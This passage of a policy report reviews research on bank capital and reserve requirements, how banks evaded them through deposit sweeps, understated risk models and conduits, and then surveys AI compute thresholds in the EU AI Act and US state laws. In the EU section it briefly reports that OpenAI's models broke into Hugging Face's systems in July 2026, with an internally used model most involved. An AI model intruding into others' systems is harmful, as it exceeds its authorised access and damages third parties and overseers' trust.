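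The picture became more complicated when four of the researchers and a new colleague returned to the episode. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, point out that regulators do not accept all of the equity in a bank's accounts as capital. They deduct items that might not absorb losses in a crisis, such as goodwill, the premium a company has paid to buy another. A bank can therefore raise its ratio by getting the deductions reduced. Between 2010 and 2012 the average bank in the exercise raised its ratio by 2.02 points, of which:

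- smaller deductions contributed 0.80;
- lower risk-weighted assets contributed 0.61;
- more equity in the accounts contributed 0.60.

Gropp and colleagues calculate that without the smaller deductions, these banks would not have materially improved their ratios relative to the comparison group. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, which attributed the relative improvement to fewer risk-weighted assets. The two studies use different statistical methods, and how much each factor contributed is uncertain. In both studies, though, extra equity, the hoped-for response, can explain little of the improvement. The price of insurance against the banks' default did not move differently for the two groups, so investors apparently did not think that the exercise had made the chosen banks safer.

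### A separate requirement for each British bank

The European exercise gave banks eight months to comply during a crisis, whereas British regulators changed requirements more gradually, during a long boom. From 1998 to 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a confidential minimum capital ratio for each bank. The minimums averaged 10.8% and ranged from 8% to 23%. Aiyar and colleagues obtained the figures for 104 banks and found 132 changes to the minimums.

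When the FSA reviewed banks, it concentrated on how they organized themselves and reported their affairs, and gave little attention to their loans. An official inquiry criticized this after the bank Northern Rock failed. In the data, changes in requirements had almost no connection with recent changes in the amounts that banks wrote off. This matters because if the FSA had raised requirements when a bank's loans were going bad, the bank might have cut lending because of the bad loans rather than the higher requirement.

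A one-point increase in a bank's requirement reduced the growth of its lending to non-financial companies by a total of 5.7 to 8 points over the quarter of the change and the next three. Aiyar and colleagues had no data on individual loans, so they could not compare two banks' lending to the same company. Instead, they estimated demand for each bank's loans from employment growth in the 14 sectors it lent to. This control is cruder, but leaving it out hardly changes the result.

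Banks well above their minimum also reacted when the requirement changed, and those with more capital to spare tended to react more strongly. They seem to have adjusted their own capital targets along with the minimum, as the bank does in Bayraktar and colleagues' model.

Their study measures lending but does not track how banks changed their capital. Earlier research on British banks, which they cite, found that capital ratios did rise with the requirements, and that banks able to raise equity cheaply raised more of it and cut risky assets less. Banks therefore respond both by raising equity and by cutting risky assets, in a mix that depends on what equity costs each bank.

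Other lenders replaced part of the lost credit. Branches of foreign banks in Britain answered to supervisors in their home countries, who mostly required a flat 8%. When the FSA raised requirements on the banks it regulated, these branches lent more, which offset about a third of the lost credit. Aiyar and colleagues did not count bonds or loans from abroad, which could have replaced some of the rest.

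### One company, several risk estimates

French data allow a closer comparison because the capital requirement differed from loan to loan. Basel II, the previous international standard, let banks use their own models to estimate how risky their borrowers were. Two banks could therefore need different amounts of capital for loans to the same company.

Fraisse, Lé and Thesmar (2017), in *The real effects of bank capital requirements*, begin with a small model of how a bank responds. It has a set of loans it would like to make, and each needs a certain amount of capital per euro lent, its capital charge. If the bank has enough capital for all of them, the charges make no difference. If it doesn't, it cuts every loan, and it cuts those with high charges most. When the loans are equally risky and their risks are independent of each other, the formula is:

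Loan made = loan wanted − charge × (capital shortfall ÷ sum of squared charges)

For example, a bank might want to make two loans of 100, one with a capital charge of 10% and the other with a charge of 5%. It needs 15 of capital but has 12, a shortfall of 3. Dividing the shortfall by the sum of the squared charges gives 3 ÷ 0.0125 = 240. The bank cuts each loan by 240 times its charge, so the first falls by 24 to 76 and the second by 12 to 88. The loans then need 7.6 + 4.4 = 12 of capital, the amount the bank has.

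To test this, Fraisse and colleagues used the corporate loans of the six largest French banking groups from 2008 to 2011, about 80% of all such loans in France. They compared different banks' loans to the same company, and the same bank's loans to different companies. The second comparison removes the effects of anything that hit the whole bank, such as trouble raising funds in the financial crisis. It also removes the effects of any decision to raise equity, so the study cannot show whether banks did so.

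The published version of *The Real Effects of Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that raising required capital by one percentage point cuts lending by 2.3% to 4.5%. Companies made up for only a limited part of this by borrowing from other banks. When a company's average requirement rose by one point, its fixed assets fell by 1.1% and its employment by 0.8%.

In the 2017 version, the main estimate was a 10% cut in lending. Higher charges still reduced lending in the later version, but by less than half as much, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one estimate in this literature. Another possible problem is that a bank that learns something bad about a company may both raise its risk estimate and lend it less, without capital playing any part. The design has to assume that the company is equally risky for all its lenders. Fraisse and colleagues also found the effect among loans with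 charges set by the standard formula, where banks have no say over the risk model, which makes this objection less serious.

### Other lenders in good years and bad

Spain changed its rules for banks in a boom and again in a crisis. In 2000 it introduced dynamic provisioning, which made banks put aside part of their profits in good years for loan losses that had not yet appeared. If a bank put aside €5 million in a good year and then lost €15 million on its loans in a bad year, it would take €5 million from what it had put aside and only €10 million from that year's profits. The rule worked much like a capital buffer that fills in a boom and empties in a slump. The amount a bank had to put aside depended on the kinds of loans it had, so the rule affected some banks much more than others.

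Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, used Spain's register of business loans to track the rule's effects. After the rule came in, banks that had to put aside more money cut their credit to a given company by more than other banks did. Companies' total credit dipped at first, but three quarters later there was no visible effect on their credit, assets, jobs or survival. When Spain loosened the rule a little in 2005, the effects were the opposite.

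In late 2008, during the financial crisis, the Spanish authorities cut the minimum size of the fund from 33% to 10% of the losses they expected on existing loans, which let banks use more of what they had saved. The banks that gained most from this change, and those that had entered the crisis with large funds, cut credit to the same company by less than other banks did. This time, companies whose bank cut credit could not easily switch to another. Jiménez and colleagues report that banks approved almost 30% fewer applications from new customers than in good times. In the published version of the study, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) estimate that an extra percentage point of buffer gave companies 9 percentage points more credit.

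In this case, the rule made banks retain profits in good years, when profits were plentiful. Banks did not sell shares and had little choice about how to respond. The rule did little to restrain the boom, since total credit hardly changed, but it preserved some lending in the slump.

All the American evidence comes from good economic years. Since 2016 the Federal Reserve has required the eight largest and most interconnected banks to hold extra capital. This surcharge rose over three years to between 1% and 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. The first year's surcharge was based on balance sheets from December 2014, before the rule was final, so the banks could not change their figures in response. *GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2019) compares these eight banks with 24 other large banks from 2014 to 2017, using supervisory records of business loans of $1 million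 or more.

For each additional percentage point of surcharge, the eight banks' loan commitments fell by about 4% relative to other banks lending to the same company. They were also 3 percentage points more likely to end a lending relationship, compared with a normal rate of about 30% a year. They asked for more collateral and rated their borrowers as less risky, either because they had moved to safer companies or because they judged the same ones more generously. Interest rates on the loans did not noticeably change. As in Spain before the crisis, companies' total borrowing did not fall, because they switched to banks that the surcharge affected less or not at all. Favara and colleagues warn that credit was easy to get in those four years and that switching might be much harder in a recession. They do not measure how much new equity the surcharge led banks to raise.

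### How large the effects are

The studies measure somewhat different things, so the numbers in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Episode | Conditions | Effect at the affected banks | Did other lenders fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU capital exercise, 2011–12 | Crisis | Loan growth 1.2 points lower per point of capital | No |
| UK bank-specific minimums, 1998–2007 | Boom | Loan growth 5.7–8 points lower per point | Foreign branches filled about a third |
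| French loans under Basel II, 2008–11 | Crisis and after | Lending 2.3–4.5% lower per point | To a limited extent |
| Spanish provisioning introduced, 2000 | Boom | Larger cuts at banks with more to put aside | Yes, within three quarters |
| Spanish buffers, from 2008 | Crisis | Companies' credit 9 points higher per point of buffer | No |
| US surcharges, 2014–17 | Boom | Loan commitments 4% lower per point | Yes |

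Most of the estimates lie between the 0.4% that the price view predicts and the 9% that the ceiling predicts. The Spanish crisis figure is close to what we would expect for a bank at its ceiling, since at a required ratio of 10% each extra unit of capital supports ten units of loans. The match may be partly luck, but a crisis is when we would expect a ceiling to limit lending, because a bank losing money in 2009 had few ways to raise capital and its customers had few other banks to turn to.

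An effect of 4% is compatible with the price view. The 0.4% estimate applies when borrowers face the same higher price everywhere. A company that already borrows from two banks can move business to the slightly cheaper one, so even a small difference in costs could open a gap of 4% between the banks' lending. This may be what happened in America, where total borrowing held up. If requirements rose for every bank, companies could not avoid the higher cost by switching, so total lending might fall by more than the American results suggest, though it might also fall by much less than 4%. None of these designs can measure the effect on total lending in that case.

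The studies also do not measure how much money banks create. If a company replaces a loan from Bank A with one from Bank B, Bank B creates a deposit just as Bank A would have. If the company sells a bond to a pension fund instead, it receives deposits that already existed. Two companies with the same total borrowing can therefore have different effects on the amount of money, and the loan data do not distinguish them.

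The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that capital limits lending. When a regulator raises one bank's requirement, that bank lends less over the next year or so than it otherwise would. Whether the economy gets less credit depends on whether other lenders make up the difference, which they have done much more in booms than in crises. Over longer periods banks can build up capital from profits, but these studies don't follow lending for long enough to show how much this weakens the effect.

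### Changes in reserve requirements

Business lending jumped in the spring of 2020, just after the Federal Reserve cut its reserve requirement to zero. It rose mainly because companies facing the pandemic drew on credit lines they had arranged earlier, and it fell back over the following year as they repaid. Deposits also grew unusually fast, while the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on a huge scale and the government was sending money to households. Nobody can isolate the effect of the cut from these other changes, because there were no unaffected banks to compare. There was little reason to expect an effect, since American banks already held several times the required reserves and the requirement was not stopping them from lending.

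The Federal Reserve had come closer to rationing reserves in October 1979, when under Paul Volcker it began to target their quantity and let the overnight interest rate move much more freely. The rate rose to almost 20%, and borrowing became very expensive. This restrained lending, but through the price of reserves. Banks could still borrow from the Federal Reserve itself, and the banking system had to get the required reserves somehow, because each week's requirement was based on deposits from two weeks before. The government also imposed direct credit controls for a few months in 1980, so the period is a poor test of reserve targeting alone. The Federal Reserve gave up reserve targeting in 1982.

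Some central banks still use the reserve ratio as an ordinary tool. China's central bank cut the ratio by half a percentage point in May 2025, which freed about 1 trillion yuan of banks' reserves. Two months later, the country's outstanding bank loans shrank for the first time in twenty years. The cut may have prevented a larger fall, but it could not make companies and households want to borrow.

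Better evidence comes from Uruguay, which raised its reserve requirements during a surge of money from abroad, with the largest increases on funds from non-residents. Cecilia Dassatti Camors, José-Luis Peydró and colleagues compared banks that lent to the same company, as in the capital studies. The banks most affected by the change cut their lending more, and companies could not fully replace the lost loans. Reserve requirements can therefore limit lending.

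Raising the reserve ratio has little effect on lending where banks can freely obtain reserves and earn interest on them, as they now can at the large Western central banks. Elsewhere, a higher ratio can limit lending or act as a tax on banks. It is hard to say in general whether that tax will affect the price of loans more than higher capital requirements do.

### How close banks are to their capital limits now

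Few large European banks are near their legal minimum. In the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025), every bank stayed above its core capital requirement through a hypothetical severe recession, although one fell below its leverage requirement. Za and Koranyi reported for Reuters that the banks' combined core capital ratio fell from 15.8% to 12.1% in this scenario. Seventeen banks would have faced limits or adjustments to dividends and bonuses in at least one year, which banks try hard to avoid.

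The British evidence showed that capital requirements still matter to banks that hold more than the minimum. Regulators in Britain and America are now loosening these requirements. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the capital British banks need from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. American regulators loosened the additional leverage requirement on the largest banks in November 2025, and they have re-proposed the remaining Basel rules, replacing a 2023 plan that would have raised requirements considerably.

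These changes will probably not produce much more lending to companies, because a bank with more capital than it needs can instead pay the surplus to its shareholders or buy government bonds. American regulators presented the leverage change mainly as a way to let large banks hold and trade more government bonds. Schmitz, Posch and Steiner (2025) argue in *Better EU banking regulation can fuel growth* that lower capital requirements do not promote growth. They trace much of the complexity of bank rules to government guarantees and tax advantages that encourage banks to borrow too much.

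The American change may provide a useful test because it applies only to the largest banks. If they then increase their lending to the same companies by more than smaller banks do, the leverage requirement was probably limiting their lending. If they buy bonds or their own shares instead, it was limiting something other than business lending.

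## How banks got round risk weights and reserve ratios

A bank can respond to a requirement by lending less or raising more capital, but it can also change the figure the requirement applies to. American banks did this with their deposits in the 1990s, and large banks later did it with the estimated risk of their loans.

### Deposits that moved overnight

In the 1990s, American banks had to hold reserves of up to 10% against checking deposits but none against personal savings deposits. The reserves earned no interest. In January 1994 the Federal Reserve allowed banks to use software that moved, or "swept", customers' money from checking to savings deposits.

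*Retail Sweep Programs and Bank Reserves, 1994–1999* (Anderson and Rasche, 2000) describes how these programs worked. The bank attached a hidden savings account to each checking account. It could move money into the savings account freely, but could take money out only six times a month. If a check arrived and the checking account was short, the software moved money back, and the sixth transfer of the month returned everything left in savings. Some early programs moved deposits out on Friday evening and returned them on Monday morning. The Federal Reserve averaged the balances at the close of each day, weekends included, so this money counted as checking deposits on only four days in seven.

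In Anderson and Rasche's example, a bank with $1 billion of assets in 1999 did not have to hold reserves against its first $5 million of checking deposits, but had to hold 3% of the next $41.5 million and 10% of the rest. Cash in its vaults counted toward the requirement.

| $ million | Before sweeping | After sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| Checking deposits, as reported | 200 | 67 |
| Savings and time deposits | 700 | 833 |
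| Required reserves | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| Vault cash | 10 | 10 |
| Deposits at the Federal Reserve | 7 | 2 |
| Loans and other assets | 983 | 988 |

The bank's customers noticed no change. Its vault cash now more than covered the requirement, and the bank kept $2 million at the Federal Reserve only because it needed that much to settle payments. It could lend or invest another $5 million, equal to 0.5% of its assets. On these numbers, the reserve requirement had been a small tax on the bank and had done little to limit its lending.

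The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Retail Sweeps and Reserves* (2001) puts the amount swept by December 1999 at about $370 billion, nearly 40% of liquid deposits. Anderson and Rasche estimate that sweeping had by then cut required reserves by $23.6 billion. Banks' actual reserves fell by only $15.3 billion, because many banks needed more cash and payment balances than they were now required to hold. They conclude that the requirement had become a "voluntary constraint" for most banks.

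The Federal Reserve could have stopped banks from using the new software. When one bank had earlier relabeled its checking deposits as seven-day deposits, with some maturing every day, the Federal Reserve reclassified them as checking deposits and applied the reserve requirement. But it chose to permit the software, and Anderson and Rasche treat the result as equivalent to a cut in the reserve ratio that each bank could make when it wanted.

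### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

Under Basel I, the first international capital standard, nearly every company loan had a risk weight of 100%. A bank needed as much capital to lend to a safe company as to a risky one, but the risky one paid more interest, so banks had an incentive to make riskier loans. Basel II was meant to remove this incentive by letting a bank use its own risk models to calculate the capital it needed, once its supervisor had approved them.

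The bank first estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. It relies mainly on the company's accounts, but it can also include judgments about factors such as the quality of the management. The regulators' formula then converts the probability into a risk weight. In the simpler version of the approach, the regulators also set the other inputs, such as the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default.

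For example, a default probability of 0.38% gives a risk weight of 65%, so the bank must hold 5.2 of capital against a loan of 100. If it had estimated 0.54%, the risk weight would have been 76% and it would have had to hold 6.1. Risk weights rise faster at low default probabilities than at high ones, so lowering the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves more capital on a loan to a safe borrower than on a loan to a risky one.

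### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Germany introduced this system in 2007, and 45 of its largest banks adopted it. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over several years. Meanwhile, each bank estimated default probabilities for all these company loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the groups whose models supervisors had approved. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the gradual approval to compare estimates that affected capital requirements with estimates that did not.

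| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–12 | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default within a year | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actually defaulted | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated default risk only where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. When two banks lent to the same company in the same year and only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement, that bank reported a default probability 22% to 29% lower than the other's. It also tended to charge a higher interest rate, which suggests that it knew the loan was riskier than it had reported.

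The gap was widest for the loans that looked safest, where the formula rewards a low estimate most. Behn and colleagues divided the loans whose estimates counted into four equal groups and worked out how much capital the unsecured part of each would have needed if the banks had predicted defaults correctly:

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults ÷ predicted | Capital required per 100 lent | Capital implied by actual defaults |
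|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In the safest group, the banks predicted that 0.06% of loans would default, but 0.53% did. Across all four groups, accurate predictions would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The financial crisis alone does not explain why the default estimates that affected capital were too low. It would have made all the estimates too low, but those that did not affect capital were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The order in which supervisors approved the models does not explain it either, because they started with the models based on the most data, which were better at predicting which borrowers would default.

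When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate of its default probability hardly changed, so the banks do not seem to have rewritten their old estimates, which would have been easy to spot. The error was larger for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it, perhaps because staff had stopped recording their doubts about borrowers. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They note that supervisors could not see the interest rates and would have needed many years of default data to prove that a model was wrong.

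Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. This fits the evidence that capital requirements affect lending, but here the requirement fell partly because the banks had underestimated the risk.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

American regulators keep a register of large loans shared among several banks, and since 2009 it has included some banks' estimates of the probability that the borrower will default. Banks that share a loan should arrive at about the same estimate, because they are lending to the same borrower. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks with the median for each loan. The most optimistic bank was on average 25% below the median and the most pessimistic 69% above it. For a borrower with a median estimate of 1%, these two banks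 would report 0.75% and 1.69%.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimate was about 0.07 points lower. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences in caution between banks don't fully explain it. It was stronger for unlisted companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates they charged, so these banks were probably setting rates using information they left out of their estimates.

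This evidence is weaker than the German evidence in one respect, because Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other rather than with actual defaults. The median bank's estimate could have been wrong. Some of the 15 banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements.

Other research suggests that not all of the disagreement is strategic. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks also found large differences in default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes the differences to the banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. A regulator who sees two different estimates for the same borrower therefore cannot assume that the lower one is dishonest.

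### Assets off the balance sheet, with the risk still on it

Before 2008, banks could also reduce the capital they needed by placing assets in a separate company, called a conduit. The conduit bought mortgages and other loans, or securities backed by them, that typically took three to five years to repay. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, which is short-term debt, usually due within 30 days. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which want very safe investments, so the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not sell new paper.

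The capital a bank needed depended on how it worded this promise. Regulators treated a "credit guarantee", which covered investors whatever happened to the assets, like a loan on the bank's own balance sheet. A "liquidity guarantee" covered investors only while the assets were not in default, so American regulators at first required no capital for it. From 2004 they required a tenth of the normal amount. A bank that needed $8 of capital to hold $100 of loans itself could then move the loans to a conduit with a liquidity guarantee and need $0.80.

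But banks defined default so narrowly that the commercial paper would almost always mature first. If the assets were losing value, investors could decline to buy new paper, and the bank would have to repay the maturing paper in full. The liquidity guarantee therefore covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee.

Conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding in July 2007, according to *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013). Citigroup's conduits had about $93 billion at the start of that year, slightly more than the bank's core capital. In August 2007 investors began to refuse new paper, and by December the total had fallen to $833 billion. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got all their money back. Only 2.5% of all the paper, including paper with weaker guarantees, had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate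 that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

Conduits might have had other purposes, such as cheap funding, but the timing and location of their growth suggest that banks used them to get round capital rules. Growth stalled after 2001, while regulators considered a higher capital charge, and resumed in 2004, when they decided against a large increase. Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of liquidity guarantees, which saved capital, but not of the guarantees that saved none. Spain and Portugal did not give conduits favorable capital treatment, and their banks did not set any up.

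### Lending that moved to other firms

Banks that used conduits kept the risk. A capital requirement can also push lending to firms it does not cover, in which case the risk leaves the bank along with the lending.

In Britain, as described earlier, branches of foreign banks replaced about a third of the credit lost when the regulator raised capital requirements. A branch is part of the parent bank, whereas a subsidiary is a separate local company under local capital rules. Aiyar and colleagues counted 173 foreign branches among the 277 banks in their data. Making every foreign bank open a subsidiary might not close the gap, even if it stopped groups with both from moving loans between them. In a companion paper, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that much of the extra lending came from competitors, not from transfers within a group. They concluded that regulators in different countries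 would have to cooperate. Basel III provides for this with the extra capital buffer for credit booms. When a country sets the buffer, foreign supervisors are supposed to apply it to their own banks' loans there.

In the United States, loans moved to investment funds and other non-banks. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, followed the ownership of large shared loans from 1993 to 2014. Among banks that owned parts of the same loan, those with less capital were more likely to sell, especially if the borrower had stopped paying and the risk weight had gone up. A fall in bank capital of one standard deviation (a typical difference between banks) raised the share of a loan owned by non-banks by 3.25 percentage points, from an average of about 23%. Loans also moved to non-banks when details of the American version of Basel III unexpectedly left some banks short of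 capital.

These were real sales, without guarantees, so the banks did become safer. But the borrowers were worse off in 2008, because loans that non-banks had funded were less likely to be renewed. This was particularly true if the lender was a hedge fund or another firm whose own funding could disappear quickly. The borrowers did not make up the difference with other shared loans.

When a fund buys a loan of 100 from a bank, it pays with a deposit, and that deposit disappears from the banking system. The company that took out the loan still owes 100, now to the fund. A capital rule that leads banks to sell loans can therefore reduce the money banks have created without reducing the amount companies have borrowed.

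### The leverage ratio and the output floor

One fix is the leverage ratio, which does not use the bank's risk estimates but still depends on what counts as an exposure. The United States already had a leverage test before 2008. New accounting rules generally brought conduits into it, but there was an exemption.

The other main repair is the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. It limits how far a bank's models can reduce its risk-weighted assets:

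Risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model total) and (72.5% × standard total)

The standard total uses the fixed weights that apply to banks without approved models. Take a bank with 1,000 of assets and invented model weights:

| Asset | Amount | Standard weight | Model weight | Standard total | Model total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 500 | 100% | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 30% | 15% | 120 | 60 |
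| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | | 620 | 310 |

With a required capital ratio of 10.5% and a leverage ratio of 3%, the bank faces three possible requirements:

- Model alone: 10.5% × 310 = 32.6
- Output floor: 10.5% × 72.5% × 620 = 47.2
- Leverage ratio: 3% × 1,000 = 30

The floor is the highest requirement, so the bank needs 47.2. If the bank lowered its default estimates enough to cut the model total from 310 to 250, the floor would keep its requirement at 47.2. Without the floor, its requirement would fall from 32.6 to 30, the minimum under the leverage ratio. If the bank instead had 100 of company loans and 500 of government bonds, the floor would require only 16.7 and the leverage ratio would set the requirement.

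Because the floor compares totals, high weights on risky loans can offset weights that are much too low on apparently safe ones. Suppose a bank has equal amounts of unsecured loans in each of the four German groups, all with a standard weight of 100%. At the 8% minimum, its models would require an average of 6.5 of capital per 100 lent. The floor would require 5.8, so it would have no effect, although actual defaults implied 9.4. Basel III also sets a minimum default probability for company loans, but at 0.05% it would barely have affected the safest German group, for which the banks reported 0.06% on average.

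Regulators can also inspect the models more closely. The European Central Bank began a review in 2017 with more than 200 inspections. Behn and colleagues doubt that closer inspection is enough, even if supervisors build the models themselves, because banks will change how they lend once they know how a model works and which loans need less capital under it.

### Risk weights or a simple high ratio

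The main objection to replacing easily influenced risk weights with a leverage ratio alone is that this would favor the riskiest assets. Suppose a bank must have 10 of capital for every 100 it lends, whatever the risk. After funding costs and expected losses, a safe loan of 100 earns 0.5 a year and a risky one earns 1.5. The return on capital is 5% for the safe loan and 15% for the risky one, so the bank prefers the risky one. With risk weights of 20% for the safe loan and 100% for the risky one, the safe loan needs only 2 of capital and its return on capital rises to 25%, so the bank prefers it.

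The output floor brings back some of this problem. When the floor sets a bank's requirement, each additional company loan of 100 requires 7.6 of capital, whether the bank's model rates the company very safe or quite risky.

Those who want a simple ratio usually also want a much higher one. Admati and Hellwig have proposed equity of 20% to 30% of total assets. At that level, shareholders have less to gain from taking large risks, because they bear more of the losses. If a bank with $100 of assets has $3 of equity and loses $10, its shareholders lose $3 and creditors or taxpayers lose the other $7. If it has $25 of equity, the shareholders lose the whole $10. A high ratio therefore weakens the main objection to an unweighted rule, but a 3% leverage ratio alone barely does.

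Simple rules are also cheaper to enforce. Behn and colleagues note that many banks have more than 100 risk models, which together have thousands of parameters, and that only the largest banks could afford the system and so get the capital savings that came with it. Behn and colleagues favor simpler rules, but they do not try to weigh the harm from under-reported risk against the benefits of extra lending or of capital charges that better match risk.

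A high minimum leverage ratio does not stop lending from moving outside banks, and could encourage it, since each loan a bank moved out would reduce its required capital by more. The best argument for combining a leverage ratio with risk weights is that they fail in different ways. Risk weights discourage a bank from filling its balance sheet with the riskiest assets, and a leverage ratio limits how much the bank gains by calling those assets safe. The combination works only if the minimum is high enough to constrain banks whose risk estimates are badly wrong, and 3% often would not be.

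### When the regulated firm produces the measure

The German banks overestimated defaults by about a fifth when their estimates did not affect how much capital they had to hold, and underestimated them by about a third when the estimates did. A regulator who had tested the models before the reform would have had good reason to trust them. Behn and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A measure's past accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it will stay accurate once a low figure saves the firm money.

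Basing a rule on a count instead of an estimate does not by itself prevent avoidance. Banks could count their checking deposits exactly, but they could also choose which deposits to call checking deposits. With conduits, they could choose the wording of a guarantee. Regulators had agreed to the treatment in both cases, so some of the avoidance resulted from their own decisions.

Firms wouldn't avoid a rule unless it cost them something, but a rule they avoid can still have an effect. Higher capital requirements, for example, reduced lending in France and Britain. The American reserve requirement came closer to having no effect, because many banks escaped its cost entirely by sweeping deposits into accounts exempt from it.

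How much a firm can distort a measure depends partly on how soon events will contradict it. Company defaults are fairly common, and Behn and colleagues had nearly 238,000 loan records to compare with the banks' predictions, yet the errors continued throughout the five years they studied. If the harm is much rarer than a loan default, as the worst accidents with AI models would be, a regulator may have almost nothing to check a firm's estimate against. Raising the requirement for everyone to allow for under-reporting is a poor substitute for checking, because it sets the requirement too high for the most accurate firms and lets the others gain more from each point they take off their estimates.

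## What compute rules require and whom they reach

A developer can count its training compute, which makes the figure harder to distort than a bank's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have used compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The duties differ, but none of the laws limits how much compute a developer may use.

The United States government set the first such threshold. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government if they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler write that these companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. California's legislature passed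 a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI.

### The European Union's two lines

The European Union's AI Act applies to "providers", the companies that put a model on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes guidelines under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

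More duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. The provider has to:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that the model will cross it;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
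- protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

The legal test for this class is capability, and crossing the compute threshold mainly shifts the burden of proof to the provider. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". The provider can argue that its model does not, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate an equally capable model below the threshold.

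A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of which is nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore use more than the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to retrain that model without taking on a provider's duties.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). This power is the closest the Act comes to a limit on developers, but the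 article does not tie it to an amount of compute, and it applies to a model's availability rather than its training.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. This could cover some research models but probably not all. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

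### Pressure to move the European line

Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, which it can do without a new law. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Euronews (2025) quoted CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, calling the threshold outdated. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, and the July text kept 10²⁵. A package of amendments that year delayed other parts of the Act but, as the National Law Review notes, left the duties on general-purpose models on schedule.

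Heim and Koessler point out that it is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers build a given model with less compute. Regulators would have reason to raise it if the models just above it turned out to be harmless, or if many small companies began to cross it.

The lobbying suggests that the duties are some burden to companies, but it does not show that they reduce training, because a company has reason to oppose even a burden too small to change its plans.

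### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a line ten times as high as Europe's, 10²⁶ operations. It counts later rounds of training as well as the main run, so a developer cannot stay below the line by moving work to the later stages. It also has a revenue test, which divides developers into two groups:

| Developer | Main duties |
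|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish basic facts about each new model on release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
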